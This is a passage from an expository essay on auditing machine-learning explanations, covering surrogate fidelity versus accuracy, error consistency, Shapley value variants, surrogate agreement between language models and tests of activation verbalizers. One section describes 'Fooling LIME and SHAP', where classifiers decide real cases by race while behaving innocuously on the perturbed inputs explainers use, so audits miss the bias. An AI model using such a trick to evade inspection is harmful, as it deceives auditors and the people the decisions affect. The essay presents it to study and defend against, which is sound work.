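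So the auditor needs to know how much agreement to expect from a rule unrelated to the model. The simplest estimate assumes that the rule and the model err independently. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a comparison of vision models with people, gives an example in which two independent observers are each 95% accurate. Both are right on 90.25% of cases and both are wrong on 0.25%, so they agree on 90.5%.

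*Error consistency* corrects for this. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) used it to compare the errors of image classifiers with those of people. Its formula is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

where agreement means that both are right or both are wrong. A value of 0 means that the errors coincide only as often as independence predicts, and 1 means that they always coincide. Rule B scores 0.89 and rule A at most 0.44. In the hospital example, the textbook rule scores 0 and the drain rule 1, although their fidelities differ by only three points.

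Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret κ using a classifier that copies some of another's answers and gives the rest independently. If the two are equally accurate, κ is the proportion copied. If their accuracies differ, κ can't reach 1, and if one of them is perfect, κ is 0 however accurate the other is. Klein and colleagues recommend a test set on which the reference classifier, here the target model, is right exactly half the time, because κ then equals the copied proportion whatever the other classifier's accuracy. Poché and colleagues balanced their test items in the same way. However, a score on such a set no longer describes the cases the model ordinarily handles.

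Accurate models make few errors, so all these figures are noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval for κ was still about 0.2 wide with 400 test cases, and wider for very accurate classifiers. A model with 90% accuracy makes about 20 errors in 200 cases. If a rule reproduces 19 of them, the estimated share is 95%, but the true share could plausibly be as low as 75%.

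Independence is also too low a baseline when some cases are hard for every model. For a stricter comparison, Stanton and colleagues trained a second student by the same procedure from a different, independently trained teacher, then measured how often it agreed with the first teacher. If both students agree with the first teacher about equally often, the agreement comes from general competence rather than copying. They give the example of three unrelated models that are 55%, 75% and 95% accurate. The weakest model can agree with the best on at most 60% of cases, while the middle model must agree with the best on at least 70%, so the middle model would look like the better copy even though neither copied the best.

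The hospital could run the equivalent test by training another network on the same X-rays, having the explainer describe it, and scoring that description against the first network. If the new description scores as well as the original, the original contains nothing specific to the network the hospital bought.

### Faithful surrogates can miss what makes a network accurate

High fidelity can also mislead a reader who wants to know why a network predicts well. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, studied networks that predict a number, such as a medical bill. For each network, Eshbaugh fitted a linear surrogate, a weighted sum of the inputs, to the network's outputs. The *linearity score* is the surrogate's R² against those outputs:

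λ = 1 − (average squared difference between network and surrogate) ÷ (variance of the network's outputs)

The linearity score measures how well the best linear description matches the network. As a check, Eshbaugh trained a network on the curve x·sin(x). The network fitted the curve well, with an R² of 0.98, and its linearity score was about zero, as it should be, since no straight line fits the curve.

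On data about medical insurance costs, the linearity score was 0.92. The other figures measure how well each model predicted the actual costs:

| Model | R² against actual costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model fitted to the costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate fitted to the network | 0.67 |

The surrogate reproduces most of the network's behaviour but none of its advantage over a simple linear model. That advantage comes from the non-linear part of the network, which accounts for only about 8% of the variance in its outputs. So despite its fidelity of 0.92, the surrogate doesn't explain why the network predicts costs so well.

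Part of the last gap, 0.11, probably comes from the fitting procedure or the choice of sample. If both linear models were least-squares fits to the same large sample, a gap that size would mean that a simple linear correction could raise the network's R² from 0.87 to 0.98, which is hard to believe for medical bills. The main finding doesn't depend on this gap, since even the linear model fitted to the costs falls well short of the network.

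Eshbaugh also trained a network on house prices from the middle 80% of the income range, then tested it on the extremes. The surrogate's fidelity to the network, measured by the linearity score, was about 0.65 both in the middle range and among the highest incomes. In the middle range, the surrogate predicted prices less accurately than the network, with a typical error of 0.72 compared with 0.52. Among the highest incomes, it was more accurate, with an error of 0.84 compared with the network's 0.93.

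A surrogate with high fidelity may still use the inputs differently from the target model. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examined open language models as stand-ins for closed ones and found that models can make matching predictions but differ in their attributions, meaning how much each part of the input contributes to the prediction.

### What recent search systems reward

For a rule that came out of a search, the auditor should find out what the search was scoring. Systems with similar descriptions differ a good deal on this point. (The best score among many candidates also tends to be inflated, whichever score it is.)

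Li, who defines faithfulness as truth to the relationships in the data, built a system called RashomonLLM from three language-model agents. The Explanation Agent reads labelled examples and writes rules for predicting the outcome, such as which customers will leave a bank. The Prediction Agent applies the rules to other cases. The Reflection Agent receives the wrong predictions with the true labels and revises the instructions for writing explanations. The agents repeat these steps until the prediction error is close to the lowest achievable. All the feedback comes from labels, and the system has no separate target model. At most, an explanation describes how the language model predicts when it follows that explanation.

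The system then merges fifty such explanations and keeps only the claims that appear in more than half of them. This is a reasonable way to find patterns in the data, because a recurring claim is less likely to be an accident of one run. But it would work poorly for auditing a particular network, because the majority vote removes that network's peculiarities.

Li's test on simulated credit scores also compares explanations with the formula that generated the data. RashomonLLM's ranking of the inputs had a correlation of 0.97 with that formula, compared with 0.71 for SHAP, but SHAP was applied to black-box models and was describing them rather than the formula.

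*AGENTIC-IMODELS* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex to invent new kinds of readable statistical model. Each candidate is a program that fits itself to a dataset and prints a description of the result. The search rewards low prediction error on 65 datasets, which is a score against labels. It also rewards printouts from which GPT-4o can answer questions such as "What does this model predict for this input?" This second score resembles fidelity, since GPT-4o has to predict the fitted model's outputs, but the correct answers came from the fitted model for only some questions. For others they came from the known formula behind the data, so a printout could pass by describing the data more accurately than it describes the model.

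A printout can also differ from the model that makes the predictions. Eight of the ten strong models that Singh and colleagues examined had a separately designed display. One of them, HingeEBM, prints a single slope for each variable but predicts with a more detailed model. The printout is then a surrogate for the predictor, and readers need to know how closely the two match. Some candidates printed answers to the 43 questions used during the search, and they did much worse on 157 questions that the search had not used.

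*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) comes closest to what an auditor needs. It doesn't involve a language model, but the scoring problem is the same. It uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines rule sets and keeps the best. A rule set's main score is the proportion of cases on which it gives the same answer as the network, so the search rewards fidelity. However, *NeuroRule* reports its results as accuracy against the labels.

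The formula recovers part of the missing information, because fidelity can never exceed 100% minus the gap between the two accuracies. In one experiment, Kodavanti and colleagues trained networks to recognise breast cancer on the middle 80% of the data and tested them on cases with extreme values. The networks were 75.9% accurate on these cases and the rules were 90.9% accurate. The rules' fidelity was therefore at most 85%, and they reproduced at most 38% of the networks' errors. Also rewarding short rule sets cut the average number of conditions from 38.6 to 1.5 and raised the rules' accuracy to 92.5%, so their fidelity was at most about 83%.

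On familiar cases from the same dataset, the networks made no errors. The rules' fidelity and accuracy were therefore both 94.7%, and the rules could not be tested on the networks' errors.

Kodavanti and colleagues take the higher accuracy on extreme cases as a sign that the rules had captured the principles behind the data. They may well be right, but capturing those principles makes the rules a worse description of the networks. A doctor who used the rules to predict a network's output on unusual tumours would be wrong at least 15% of the time and would greatly overestimate the network's reliability.

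Another experiment supports the same conclusion. Kodavanti and colleagues generated random inputs, recorded the network's answers, and evolved rules from those alone. The new rules were less accurate on the real data, scoring 86.7% on the extreme breast cancer cases. The researchers explain that the network draws poor boundaries where it had little training data, and that the new rules copied more of those boundaries. If so, the less accurate rules may be more faithful to the network. Checking this would require the fidelity figures, which the paper's tables leave out.

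### When a good description of the data is the goal

A search that rewards accuracy is still appropriate if its user wants to learn about the data. A hospital that discovers its network relies on chest drains has little reason to keep it and would do better with a readable rule that finds collapsed lungs. The rule's failure to copy the network would then be an advantage. Bewley allows for discarding the black box once it has helped to produce a good replacement. The NeuroRule results look much better when judged by accuracy, since a clinic would rather use short rules that are right on 91% of unusual cases than a network that is right on 76%.

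The systems that reward accuracy also predict accurately. RashomonLLM predicted which customers would leave the bank with 92.1% accuracy, against 90.2% for the winning entry in a public competition on the same data. In a larger test, on clicks in a live-streaming app, the underlying language model scored 65.0% without explanations and 77.1% with the full system. HingeEBM predicted almost as well as TabPFN, a strong black-box model, and GPT-4o answered 71% of the held-out questions from HingeEBM's printout and 17% from TabPFN's.

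A network can help produce a rule about the data even if the rule doesn't describe the network faithfully. Kodavanti and colleagues compared rules evolved to match a network with rules evolved directly from the labels. The network-guided rules were more accurate in 15 of 18 comparisons, though usually by less than three points. They attribute this to the network smoothing out noise in the labels. In Eshbaugh's insurance data, by contrast, the linear model fitted directly to the costs was better than the one fitted to the network. Someone who wants a rule about the data should therefore try both methods and compare the rules' accuracy on new cases.

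An auditor may need both kinds of rule, because the drain rule shows what the hospital's network does and the textbook rule shows what it should do. The thirty images on which they differ are the network's errors. Some researchers already report both comparisons. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) learns logical rules from networks trained on people's preferences, and scores their agreement with the network and with the known preferences separately. Selbæk and Hammer likewise score each rebuilt predictor against both the target model's outputs and the real outcomes. For a two-class task, readers can use these two scores and the target model's error rate to calculate how many of the model's errors a rule reproduces.

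## Choosing inputs on which rival explanations disagree

A rule can match nearly all of a model's outputs and still name the wrong input. Suppose a second hospital also runs a network that flags every X-ray with a chest drain. Patients with drains are often too ill to leave the ward, so staff X-ray them in bed with a portable machine, which prints the word PORTABLE in the corner of the image. An explainer sees some of these X-rays with the network's verdicts and proposes that the network flags images with that word. In 1,000 X-rays, the drain and the word nearly always go together:

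| X-rays | Network | Drain rule | Printed-word rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 475 with drain and word | flag | flag | flag |
| 475 with neither | no flag | no flag | no flag |
| 25 with drain only | flag | flag | no flag |
| 25 with word only | no flag | no flag | flag |

The printed-word rule has a fidelity of 95% on the original set, although the network ignores the word. If the auditor assembles a new set in which the two features vary independently, with 250 X-rays for each combination, the rule's fidelity falls to 50%. On the 50 X-rays in the original set where the features disagree, its fidelity is zero. The drain rule has a fidelity of 100% in all three cases.

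Making the features independent does not always expose the wrong rule. If each feature appeared in only 19% of images, two independent features would still agree on 69% of them, mostly because both were absent. The auditor should therefore balance the features or separately score the images on which they disagree.

As at the first hospital, a small random sample may contain no disagreements. The auditor would need 59 random X-rays for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the features disagreed on only one image in a thousand, the auditor would need about 3,000. If they never disagreed, no amount of ordinary data would help, because four rules would fit every image. The network might respond to the drain, to the word, to either, or only to both together. The auditor could tell which by testing one image with only a drain and one with only the word.

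The same ambiguity arises in training. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) describes the Rashomon effect, in which several models perform almost equally well but rely on different features. Had the hospital trained ten networks on these X-rays, some might have learned to rely on the drain and others on the word. Even complete knowledge of the data would not let an explainer identify which network it was describing.

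The auditor could search the hospital's archive for real X-rays on which the explanations disagree. There should be about 500 among 10,000 past X-rays. But patients who have a drain and can still walk to the radiology department are probably healthier than the others, so their images may differ in other ways. Painting the word out of an image changes only one thing, but it may leave a smudge that no real X-ray has. Researchers have debated a similar trade-off in SHAP, the method that divides a model's output among its inputs.

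### Credit for an input the model ignores

SHAP uses the Shapley value, an idea from game theory for dividing a reward among players. To apply it to a model, one reveals the inputs one at a time, records how much each changes the expected output, and averages each input's changes over every possible order. The difficulty is computing the expected output while some inputs are hidden.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two kinds of Shapley values, which differ in how they fill in hidden inputs. The *observational* kind uses values that usually accompany the known inputs, while the *interventional* kind draws values from the whole population, whatever the known inputs are.

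A very small model shows the difference. Let f = x₁, so the model returns its first input and ignores its second. Both inputs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they are jointly normal with correlation ρ. Someone who knows only x₂ then expects x₁ to be ρx₂. The expected outputs are:

| Known inputs | Observational | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | x₁ | x₁ |
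| x₂ only | ρx₂ | 0 |
| Both | x₁ | x₁ |

There are two possible orders. In the observational version, revealing x₂ first moves the expected output from 0 to ρx₂, while revealing it second changes nothing. The average is

credit for x₂ = ½(ρx₂ − 0) + ½(x₁ − x₁) = ρx₂/2

and x₁ receives the rest, x₁ − ρx₂/2. In the interventional version, revealing x₂ changes nothing in either order, so x₂ gets zero and x₁ gets all the credit.

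Observational values can look strange because they can be nonzero for an input the model ignores. If ρ = 0.9, x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 2, the model's output is 0, which is also its average output. Yet the observational values are +0.9 for x₂, which the model ignores, and −0.9 for x₁, which it uses. In the X-ray example, the network's output is 1 for an image with both a drain and the printed word, and its average output is 0.5. Observational values divide the difference of 0.5 into 0.275 for the drain and 0.225 for the word, while interventional values assign all of it to the drain.

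Observational values are still useful, because the printed word carries information about what the network will do. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, a statistics paper, recommends this version to anyone who wants to know which inputs carry information about the prediction in the population that produced the data. It also says that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program, compute interventional values by default. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two versions agree only when the inputs are independent, and they ask researchers to report which one they used.

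Chen and colleagues computed interventional and observational values for a linear model trained on real data to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, so its interventional value was zero, but its observational value was nonzero because body mass index is correlated with inputs the model did use. Chen and colleagues point out that observational values could therefore help someone check whether a model depends indirectly on a sensitive attribute that its builders left out.

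Chen and colleagues considered people who have been refused a loan and want to know what to change. They trained a model to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then set up to ten of them to the population average in that order. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, so the experiment illustrates what the interventional value means more than it tests it. In a linear model, the interventional value of an input is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the prediction changes when that input is set to the average.

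In the biology case, Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking genes by observational value recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional value, because observational values gave some credit to genes the model had ignored. This would help a biologist looking for genes to test, but it would mislead someone auditing the model. Chen and colleagues describe the interventional values as true to the model and the observational ones as true to the data.

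A fidelity score on ordinary data may not distinguish an explanation that describes the model from one that describes only its data. Selbæk and Hammer, who rebuild a model's predictions from its explanation, tried TreeSHAP's interventional version and one meant to respect correlations. Their average scores differed by only 0.0004. The two versions may have given similar values on those datasets, or they may have differed in ways that ordinary test cases could not show.

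### When the test inputs are unrealistic

Interventional values break correlations between inputs, so computing them requires the model's output on combinations that never occur, such as a very low body weight with a very large waist. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue that this can produce incorrect explanations and hide a model's dependence on sensitive attributes. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, imagine a model that is right about every realistic input but behaves differently on unrealistic ones. Its interventional explanation could be drastically wrong about how it treats real cases.

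SHAP and LIME both alter an input and record how the output changes, but many of the altered inputs look unlike real data. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that someone could exploit this deliberately. Slack and colleagues built classifiers that decided real cases by race or gender alone but behaved innocuously on the artificial ones. They report that, on data about reoffending, violent crime and loans, standard explanations did not identify the sensitive attribute as important. A hospital is unlikely to build its own network this way, but a vendor who needs to pass an inspection has a reason to.

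Several replies make the altered inputs more realistic or try to detect the attack. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* reports that LIME and SHAP resist the attack better when the altered inputs resemble the training data. Using such inputs changed LIME's values considerably but SHAP's only a little. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* presents a way to detect the attack and finds SHAP easier to defend than LIME, because SHAP's altered inputs are already more realistic.

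These repairs can make rival explanations harder to tell apart, because the more closely test inputs resemble ordinary data, the more often the explanations agree on them. Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise that fixes the known inputs by intervention but averages only over realistic combinations. In the X-ray example, suppose "realistic" meant only images in which the drain and the word agree. Fixing the word would then fix the drain as well, and the unused word would receive half the credit. The compromise can distinguish the two rules only if the realistic images include some on which the rules differ.

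*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) is more pessimistic. It argues that explanations of black boxes have an ambiguity that nobody can resolve, even in principle, so they are of little use when the parties' interests conflict. Real cases from an archive still offer an auditor some protection. Slack and colleagues built their classifiers to discriminate on real cases, so an auditor who collected real cases in which race and the supposedly innocent feature pointed to different verdicts would see the discrimination.

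### Whether to use surrogates at all

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should not rely on surrogates for important decisions, partly because a surrogate can behave almost identically to a model while using completely different features. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Since race is correlated with both in the data Rudin examined, a surrogate could match many of such a model's outputs with the rule "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black", even though the model does not use race.

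Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica fitted a linear surrogate that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be non-linear and may not depend on race except through its correlations with age and criminal history. If so, including race could have improved the surrogate's fit only because a linear model cannot capture the non-linear effects of the other inputs. Scoring the same record twice, with only the race changed, would test for direct use, but outsiders cannot easily do that with a proprietary system. The test also would not rule out large differences between groups caused by inputs correlated with race. Rudin suggests calling such surrogates "summaries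 of predictions" instead of explanations.

Two of Rudin's other arguments seem weaker. Rudin argues that an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because a perfectly faithful one would equal the original model and make it unnecessary. But a complicated network can compute something simple. In the hospital example, the drain rule matches the network perfectly, and discovering the rule would persuade the hospital to stop using the network. Rudin also argues that nobody can trust a surrogate that agrees with the model 90% of the time, because it is wrong the other 10%. That is a serious problem if the errors could be anywhere, but a much smaller one if the auditor knows which inputs they affect.

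Rudin recommends using models that people can read from the start instead. A three-rule model based on age and past crimes predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 factors. Selbæk and Hammer's results offer some support. They measured how well models rank positive cases above negative ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Black boxes averaged 0.917, a readable additive model fitted directly to the outcomes scored 0.900, and a predictor rebuilt from SHAP scored 0.895. Someone who only wanted a readable predictor would therefore have gained nothing by training a black box and explaining it, but an auditor still has to explain a network that is already in use.

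Defenders of surrogates mostly argue that an explanation can be useful without being exact. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, note that people rely on human experts, whose explanations often don't match how the experts reached their judgments. They cite an experiment in which explanations helped users predict how a model's outputs would change with its inputs. In another, highlighting the influential parts of chest X-rays made radiologists working with an AI system 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions. But Hatherley and colleagues accept that such explanations may not reveal a model's reliance on spurious correlations, which is what the hospital needs to know. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) asks researchers to state the limits of each explanation and validate it within them. Jacovi and Goldberg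 give similar advice.

### Language models that agree on the answer

The same issue arises when researchers study an open language model, whose weights are public, hoping their findings also apply to a closed one. *Surrogate Fidelity*, from June 2026, proposes a hierarchy of tests for whether two models agree. At the observational level, they agree if they give similar outputs. At the causal level, they agree if removing the same piece of text changes both outputs in the same way. At the structural level, they agree if their internal values also respond alike, which researchers can check only with access to both models.

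The experimenters compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, using 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each question, they computed how strongly the model favoured "yes" over "no", then removed pieces of the prompt one at a time and recorded the change. They measured agreement by r², the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a straight-line fit to the other's accounts for. These are the medians over pairs of models:

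| Questions | Agreement on outputs | Agreement on effects of removing text |
|---|---|---|
| All, removing sentences | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| All, removing single words | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Correct answer is yes | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Correct answer is no | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Correct answer is yes, both models right | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Correct answer is no, both models right | 0.20 | 0.51 |

In the first two rows, models that agree on the answer often disagree about which text led to it, especially for single words. The remaining rows, all for removed sentences, complicate that conclusion. Two competent models both favour "yes" when the correct answer is yes and "no" when it is no, and this alone produces a high r² for outputs over all the questions together. Among questions with the same correct answer, most of the gap between agreement on outputs and agreement on which text mattered disappears. When both models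 are right, the gap reverses, probably partly because keeping only the questions on which both models lean the same way leaves less variation in outputs to explain. Anyone who uses agreement on outputs to choose a stand-in should at least calculate it separately for each correct answer.

Structural agreement was a poor guide to causal agreement. The median agreement among the open models in how they distributed attention across the text was 0.90, but one model's attention accounted for only about 0.2% of the variation in how another responded to removed sentences. Testing internal values properly requires intervening on them.

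A stand-in can still be useful for some prompts. The experimenters used Qwen 2.5 14B to predict which sentence of the passage mattered most to GPT-4o. On the third of prompts where one sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, it picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple method based on shared words and 29% for chance. On the other prompts, it was right only 47% of the time. The experimenters acknowledge that removing text can create unusual prompts with side effects, an objection critics also make to interventional Shapley values.

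### A rule that gained fidelity as its concepts got worse

*J-Miner* (August 2026) shows that an explanation can become less accurate about a model's internal evidence while its fidelity rises. Each explanation is a rule that combines 16 yes-or-no variables named after words, such as "bad" and "amazing". A variable is on when the classifier's internal values point towards that word, which usually does not appear in the text.

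To run the rules without the classifier, the experimenters trained a small language model, called a reader, to predict from the text which variables should be on. They trained one reader only to match the classifier's variables and another to match its verdicts as well, without changing the rules. F1 measures, from 0 to 1, how well a reader recovers the classifier's variables. The last row shows a model of the same size that predicts the verdict directly.

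| Source of the prediction | Fidelity | F1 for the variables |
|---|---|---|
| Rule with the classifier's own variables | 88.8% | – |
| Rule with reader trained on variables | 91.1% | 0.686 |
| Rule with reader trained on variables and verdicts | 93.3% | 0.655 |
| Direct prediction, no variables or rule | 92.8% | – |

The rules agreed with the classifier more often when they ran on an imperfect copy of its variables than on the real ones. Training on verdicts rewards a reader for getting a variable wrong if the error leads to the right verdict. The second reader got about four of the 16 variables wrong on a typical text, but when its errors changed the rule's score, they moved it towards the classifier's verdict 91% of the time. For sarcasm detection, fidelity rose from 75.0% with the classifier's own variables to 89.3% with the second reader, whose F1 was only 0.363. So the system with an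 average fidelity of 93.3% often gives different reasons from the classifier's. The version that averages 88.8% is better evidence about how the classifier decides.

Even that version largely describes the task. On 281 test cases that the classifier got wrong, the rules reproduced 66.2% of its errors, compared with 50.9% for rules based on words in the text. The experimenters then refitted the rules' weights to the labels instead of the classifier's outputs. Average fidelity barely changed, at 88.7%, and the rules still reproduced 63.7% of the errors. The weights therefore reflect little that is specific to the classifier. The choice of variables may reflect more, because the experimenters used the classifier's outputs to select them.

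Changing the inputs gave better evidence. For each text, the experimenters found the variable that contributed most to the rule's score and deleted the words associated with it. The classifier's output moved in the predicted direction 12 percentage points more often after these deletions than after random deletions of the same length. There would be no particular reason to expect this from a rule that merely matched the classifier's ordinary outputs. But deleting a word can switch several variables at once, so the result does not show that any one variable caused the change.

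### Stated rules and actual predictions

When a language model explains its predictions, one can compare the rule it states with the predictions it makes. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 twenty small classification tasks. Each prompt contained 60 labelled points on a plane, in patterns such as spirals and checkerboards, and the model had to label a 20 × 20 grid of new points. They also asked the model for the rule behind its predictions and drew the boundary that the rule implied.

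In six tasks, both the predictions and the stated rule fitted the true pattern. In four, the predictions largely fitted but the rule did not. In the other ten, neither fitted. The rule was therefore wrong about the data in 14 of the 20 tasks, but it may have been wrong about the model in fewer. Garnelo and Czarnecki compared both the predictions and the rules with the true pattern, but did not report how often the predictions and rules agreed with each other. In the four tasks with good predictions and a bad rule, the rule clearly did not match the model's predictions. In the ten failures, the rule could have accurately described how the model went wrong. Scoring each rule against the model's own labels on the 400 grid points would test this, and the most useful points are those where the rule and the true pattern give different labels.

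The same tasks also show that a high fidelity score can be weak evidence of the model's method. Garnelo and Czarnecki looked for standard algorithms that reproduce the model's labels. A Gaussian process, which makes smooth predictions from the labels of nearby points, agreed with the model on 91.6% of the grid. Copying the label of the nearest example agreed on 91.0%. The 0.6-point gap between these different procedures is little reason to prefer one as a description of the model. A better test would add points on which the two algorithms disagree, most of which probably lie near the boundaries between classes.

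## Withholding the model from the explainer

An auditor can also test an explainer by running it again without any information from the target model. In the first hospital, the explainer saw twenty X-rays with the network's verdicts and proposed the textbook rule, that the network flags visible air around the lung. As a control, the auditor asks it the same question about the same X-rays but leaves out the verdicts. If it gives the same answer, it could have written its first explanation without learning anything about the network.

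Such a tie shows that the procedure didn't need the target model. This removes the evidence for the explanation, but the explanation may still be true. If the network had learned to look for air, the explainer would have written the same sentence in both runs and been right both times. Similarly, if an explainer scores as well on a benchmark without the target model as with it, a high score doesn't show how well the explainer reads models.

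### Feature names and labels

For a model that predicts from a table, the control run gives the explainer only the column names and the task. A language model can guess that existing debt matters to a model of loan defaults without seeing any of its predictions. The guess will often be right, because accurate models tend to use informative columns, but it will be wrong for a model that relies on something odd. Auditors most need to catch models of this kind.

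Kroeger, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *Are Large Language Models Post Hoc Explainers?*, gave language models examples of a classifier's inputs and outputs and asked which features mattered most. Across four datasets and two kinds of classifier, the language models picked the most important feature about 72% of the time. The sample prompt calls the features A, B, C and so on, so the explainer can't guess a feature's importance from its name.

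Even with anonymous names, the answer may describe the data rather than the classifier. An accurate classifier's outputs are nearly the same as the labels, so an explainer could answer by finding the feature that best predicts the label. A second control would replace the classifier's outputs in the prompt with the labels. If the explainer still picks the right feature 72% of the time, the score reflects nothing specific to the classifier. It would also help to know how often giving the same answer for every case would be right, since some classifiers rely mainly on one feature throughout.

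### How a language model reads activations

Researchers have argued most about this control in connection with *activation verbalization*, in which a second language model describes the target model's activations. This second model, the *verbalizer*, is the explainer. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the target model on a text, such as "My name is Maria Silva", and record its activations at one layer, for one token or for all of them.
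2. Write a question for the verbalizer, such as "What is this person's favourite food?", and add placeholder tokens to it.
3. While the verbalizer processes the question, insert the recorded activations at the placeholders.
4. Let the verbalizer write its answer in the ordinary way.

Methods differ in how they insert the activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, use

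h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v ÷ ‖v‖

where h is the verbalizer's own activation at the placeholder, v is the recorded activation, and the bars denote a vector's length. The formula rescales v to the length of h, so activations from any layer arrive at a similar strength.

The verbalizer is meant to report *privileged* information, which is in the target model's internal state but can't be obtained from the input or by prompting the model. But the verbalizer is also a language model, so it might recover the name Maria Silva from the activations and then use its own knowledge to guess a food from the name.

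### The input-only baseline

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) examines whether earlier tests of verbalizers could distinguish these possibilities. It covers two methods. Patchscopes uses an untrained verbalizer and inserts one token's activation into each of its layers in turn. This produces one answer per layer, and a question counts as answered correctly if any of them is right. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) first trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations, then gives it the activations of every token and takes a single answer.

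The six tasks ask for a fact about something in the text: a country's currency, a dish's country, an athlete's sport or position, a product's maker, or a star's constellation. For the input-only baseline, the researchers gave the same language model the original text and the question, but no activations. These are the average scores when target and verbalizer were copies of one model:

| Model | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
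|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 68% | 27% | 61% |

LIT's 64% shows that the activations carry information about the text, because the verbalizer never saw the text. But an auditor who has the text can do equally well by asking an ordinary language model about it.

Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations. It reproduced the text nearly word for word from the activations of every token, but when given only one token's activations, it kept the gist and changed the details. For example, a team "moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became a team moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005. When an ordinary Llama answered the six kinds of question from the full reconstructions, its average score was again 64%. A verbalizer could therefore reach LIT's score just by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge,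 although this doesn't prove that LIT works that way.

### When target and verbalizer know different things

To separate the two sources of knowledge, Li and colleagues taught the target model facts that the verbalizer had never seen. They invented 72 people, each with a country and five favourites such as a food and a sport, and trained the target on 500 biographies and interviews per person. They then recorded the target's activations on "My name is" followed by a name.

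There were three versions of the facts. In the first, the facts suit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. The second shuffles them, so he comes from France and likes skiing. In the third, everything is made up, and Gravos Brixuna of Veloria plays Zephyrball. For Llama, the methods named the right country this often:

| Facts the target learned | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
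|---|---|---|---|
| Suited to the name | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Shuffled | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Made up | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The shuffled facts show that LIT's score in the first row, twice the text-only baseline's, doesn't come from privileged information. When LIT read activations from the target that had learned the shuffled facts, its answers matched that target's countries 3% of the time and the original countries 94% of the time, so it was guessing from the names. The text-only baseline did worse in the first row partly because it tended to give long answers or refuse, and only the first 20 tokens counted. A win over this baseline can therefore come from a difference in answering style, and an auditor should check for this before attributing the win to access to the target model.

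Patchscopes has a different advantage in that it gets many attempts at each question. On the shuffled facts, it got the favourite sport right 24% of the time. An ordinary Llama given no activations got it right 19% of the time with the same number of attempts.

The zeros in the last row are harder to interpret. The target had learned the made-up facts, since it correctly completed 50–92% of sentences about them, depending on the attribute. But it may not have retrieved "Veloria" when given only "My name is Gravos Brixuna", in which case the activations contained no information about Veloria. In a larger version with at most ten possible values per attribute, a simple classifier trained on the activations was right 18–38% of the time, so the activations probably held a little information about the attributes.

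The reverse experiment avoids this problem. Li and colleagues trained the verbalizer, but not the target, on the made-up facts about people. LIT still gave answers that matched these facts 12–45% of the time. The target's activations could supply at most a name, so the verbalizer added the rest.

Using a verbalizer from another model family has not yet solved the problem. When Ministral read Llama's activations, LIT scored no more than 20% on any of the six original tasks. Li and colleagues acknowledge that better training might change this.

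One proposal is to test verbalizers on facts that only the target knows, either because someone trained them into it or because its training data is more recent. Another is to collect questions that the target and the verbalizer answer differently. Suppose the target names Canberra as Australia's capital, and the verbalizer names Sydney when it doesn't have the target's activations. If the verbalizer switches to Canberra when it receives them, it has probably read something from them. The verbalizer can't score well on such a set from its own knowledge, because its own answers never match the target's.

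### Activation oracles

*Activation Oracles* gives a partial answer. An activation oracle is a verbalizer trained on a wide mixture of tasks. The roughly one million training examples include questions about a hidden instruction, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the recorded activations. The researchers trained each oracle on an ordinary model and then applied it to versions of that model that had been trained further, so the oracle had never learned the facts it was supposed to find.

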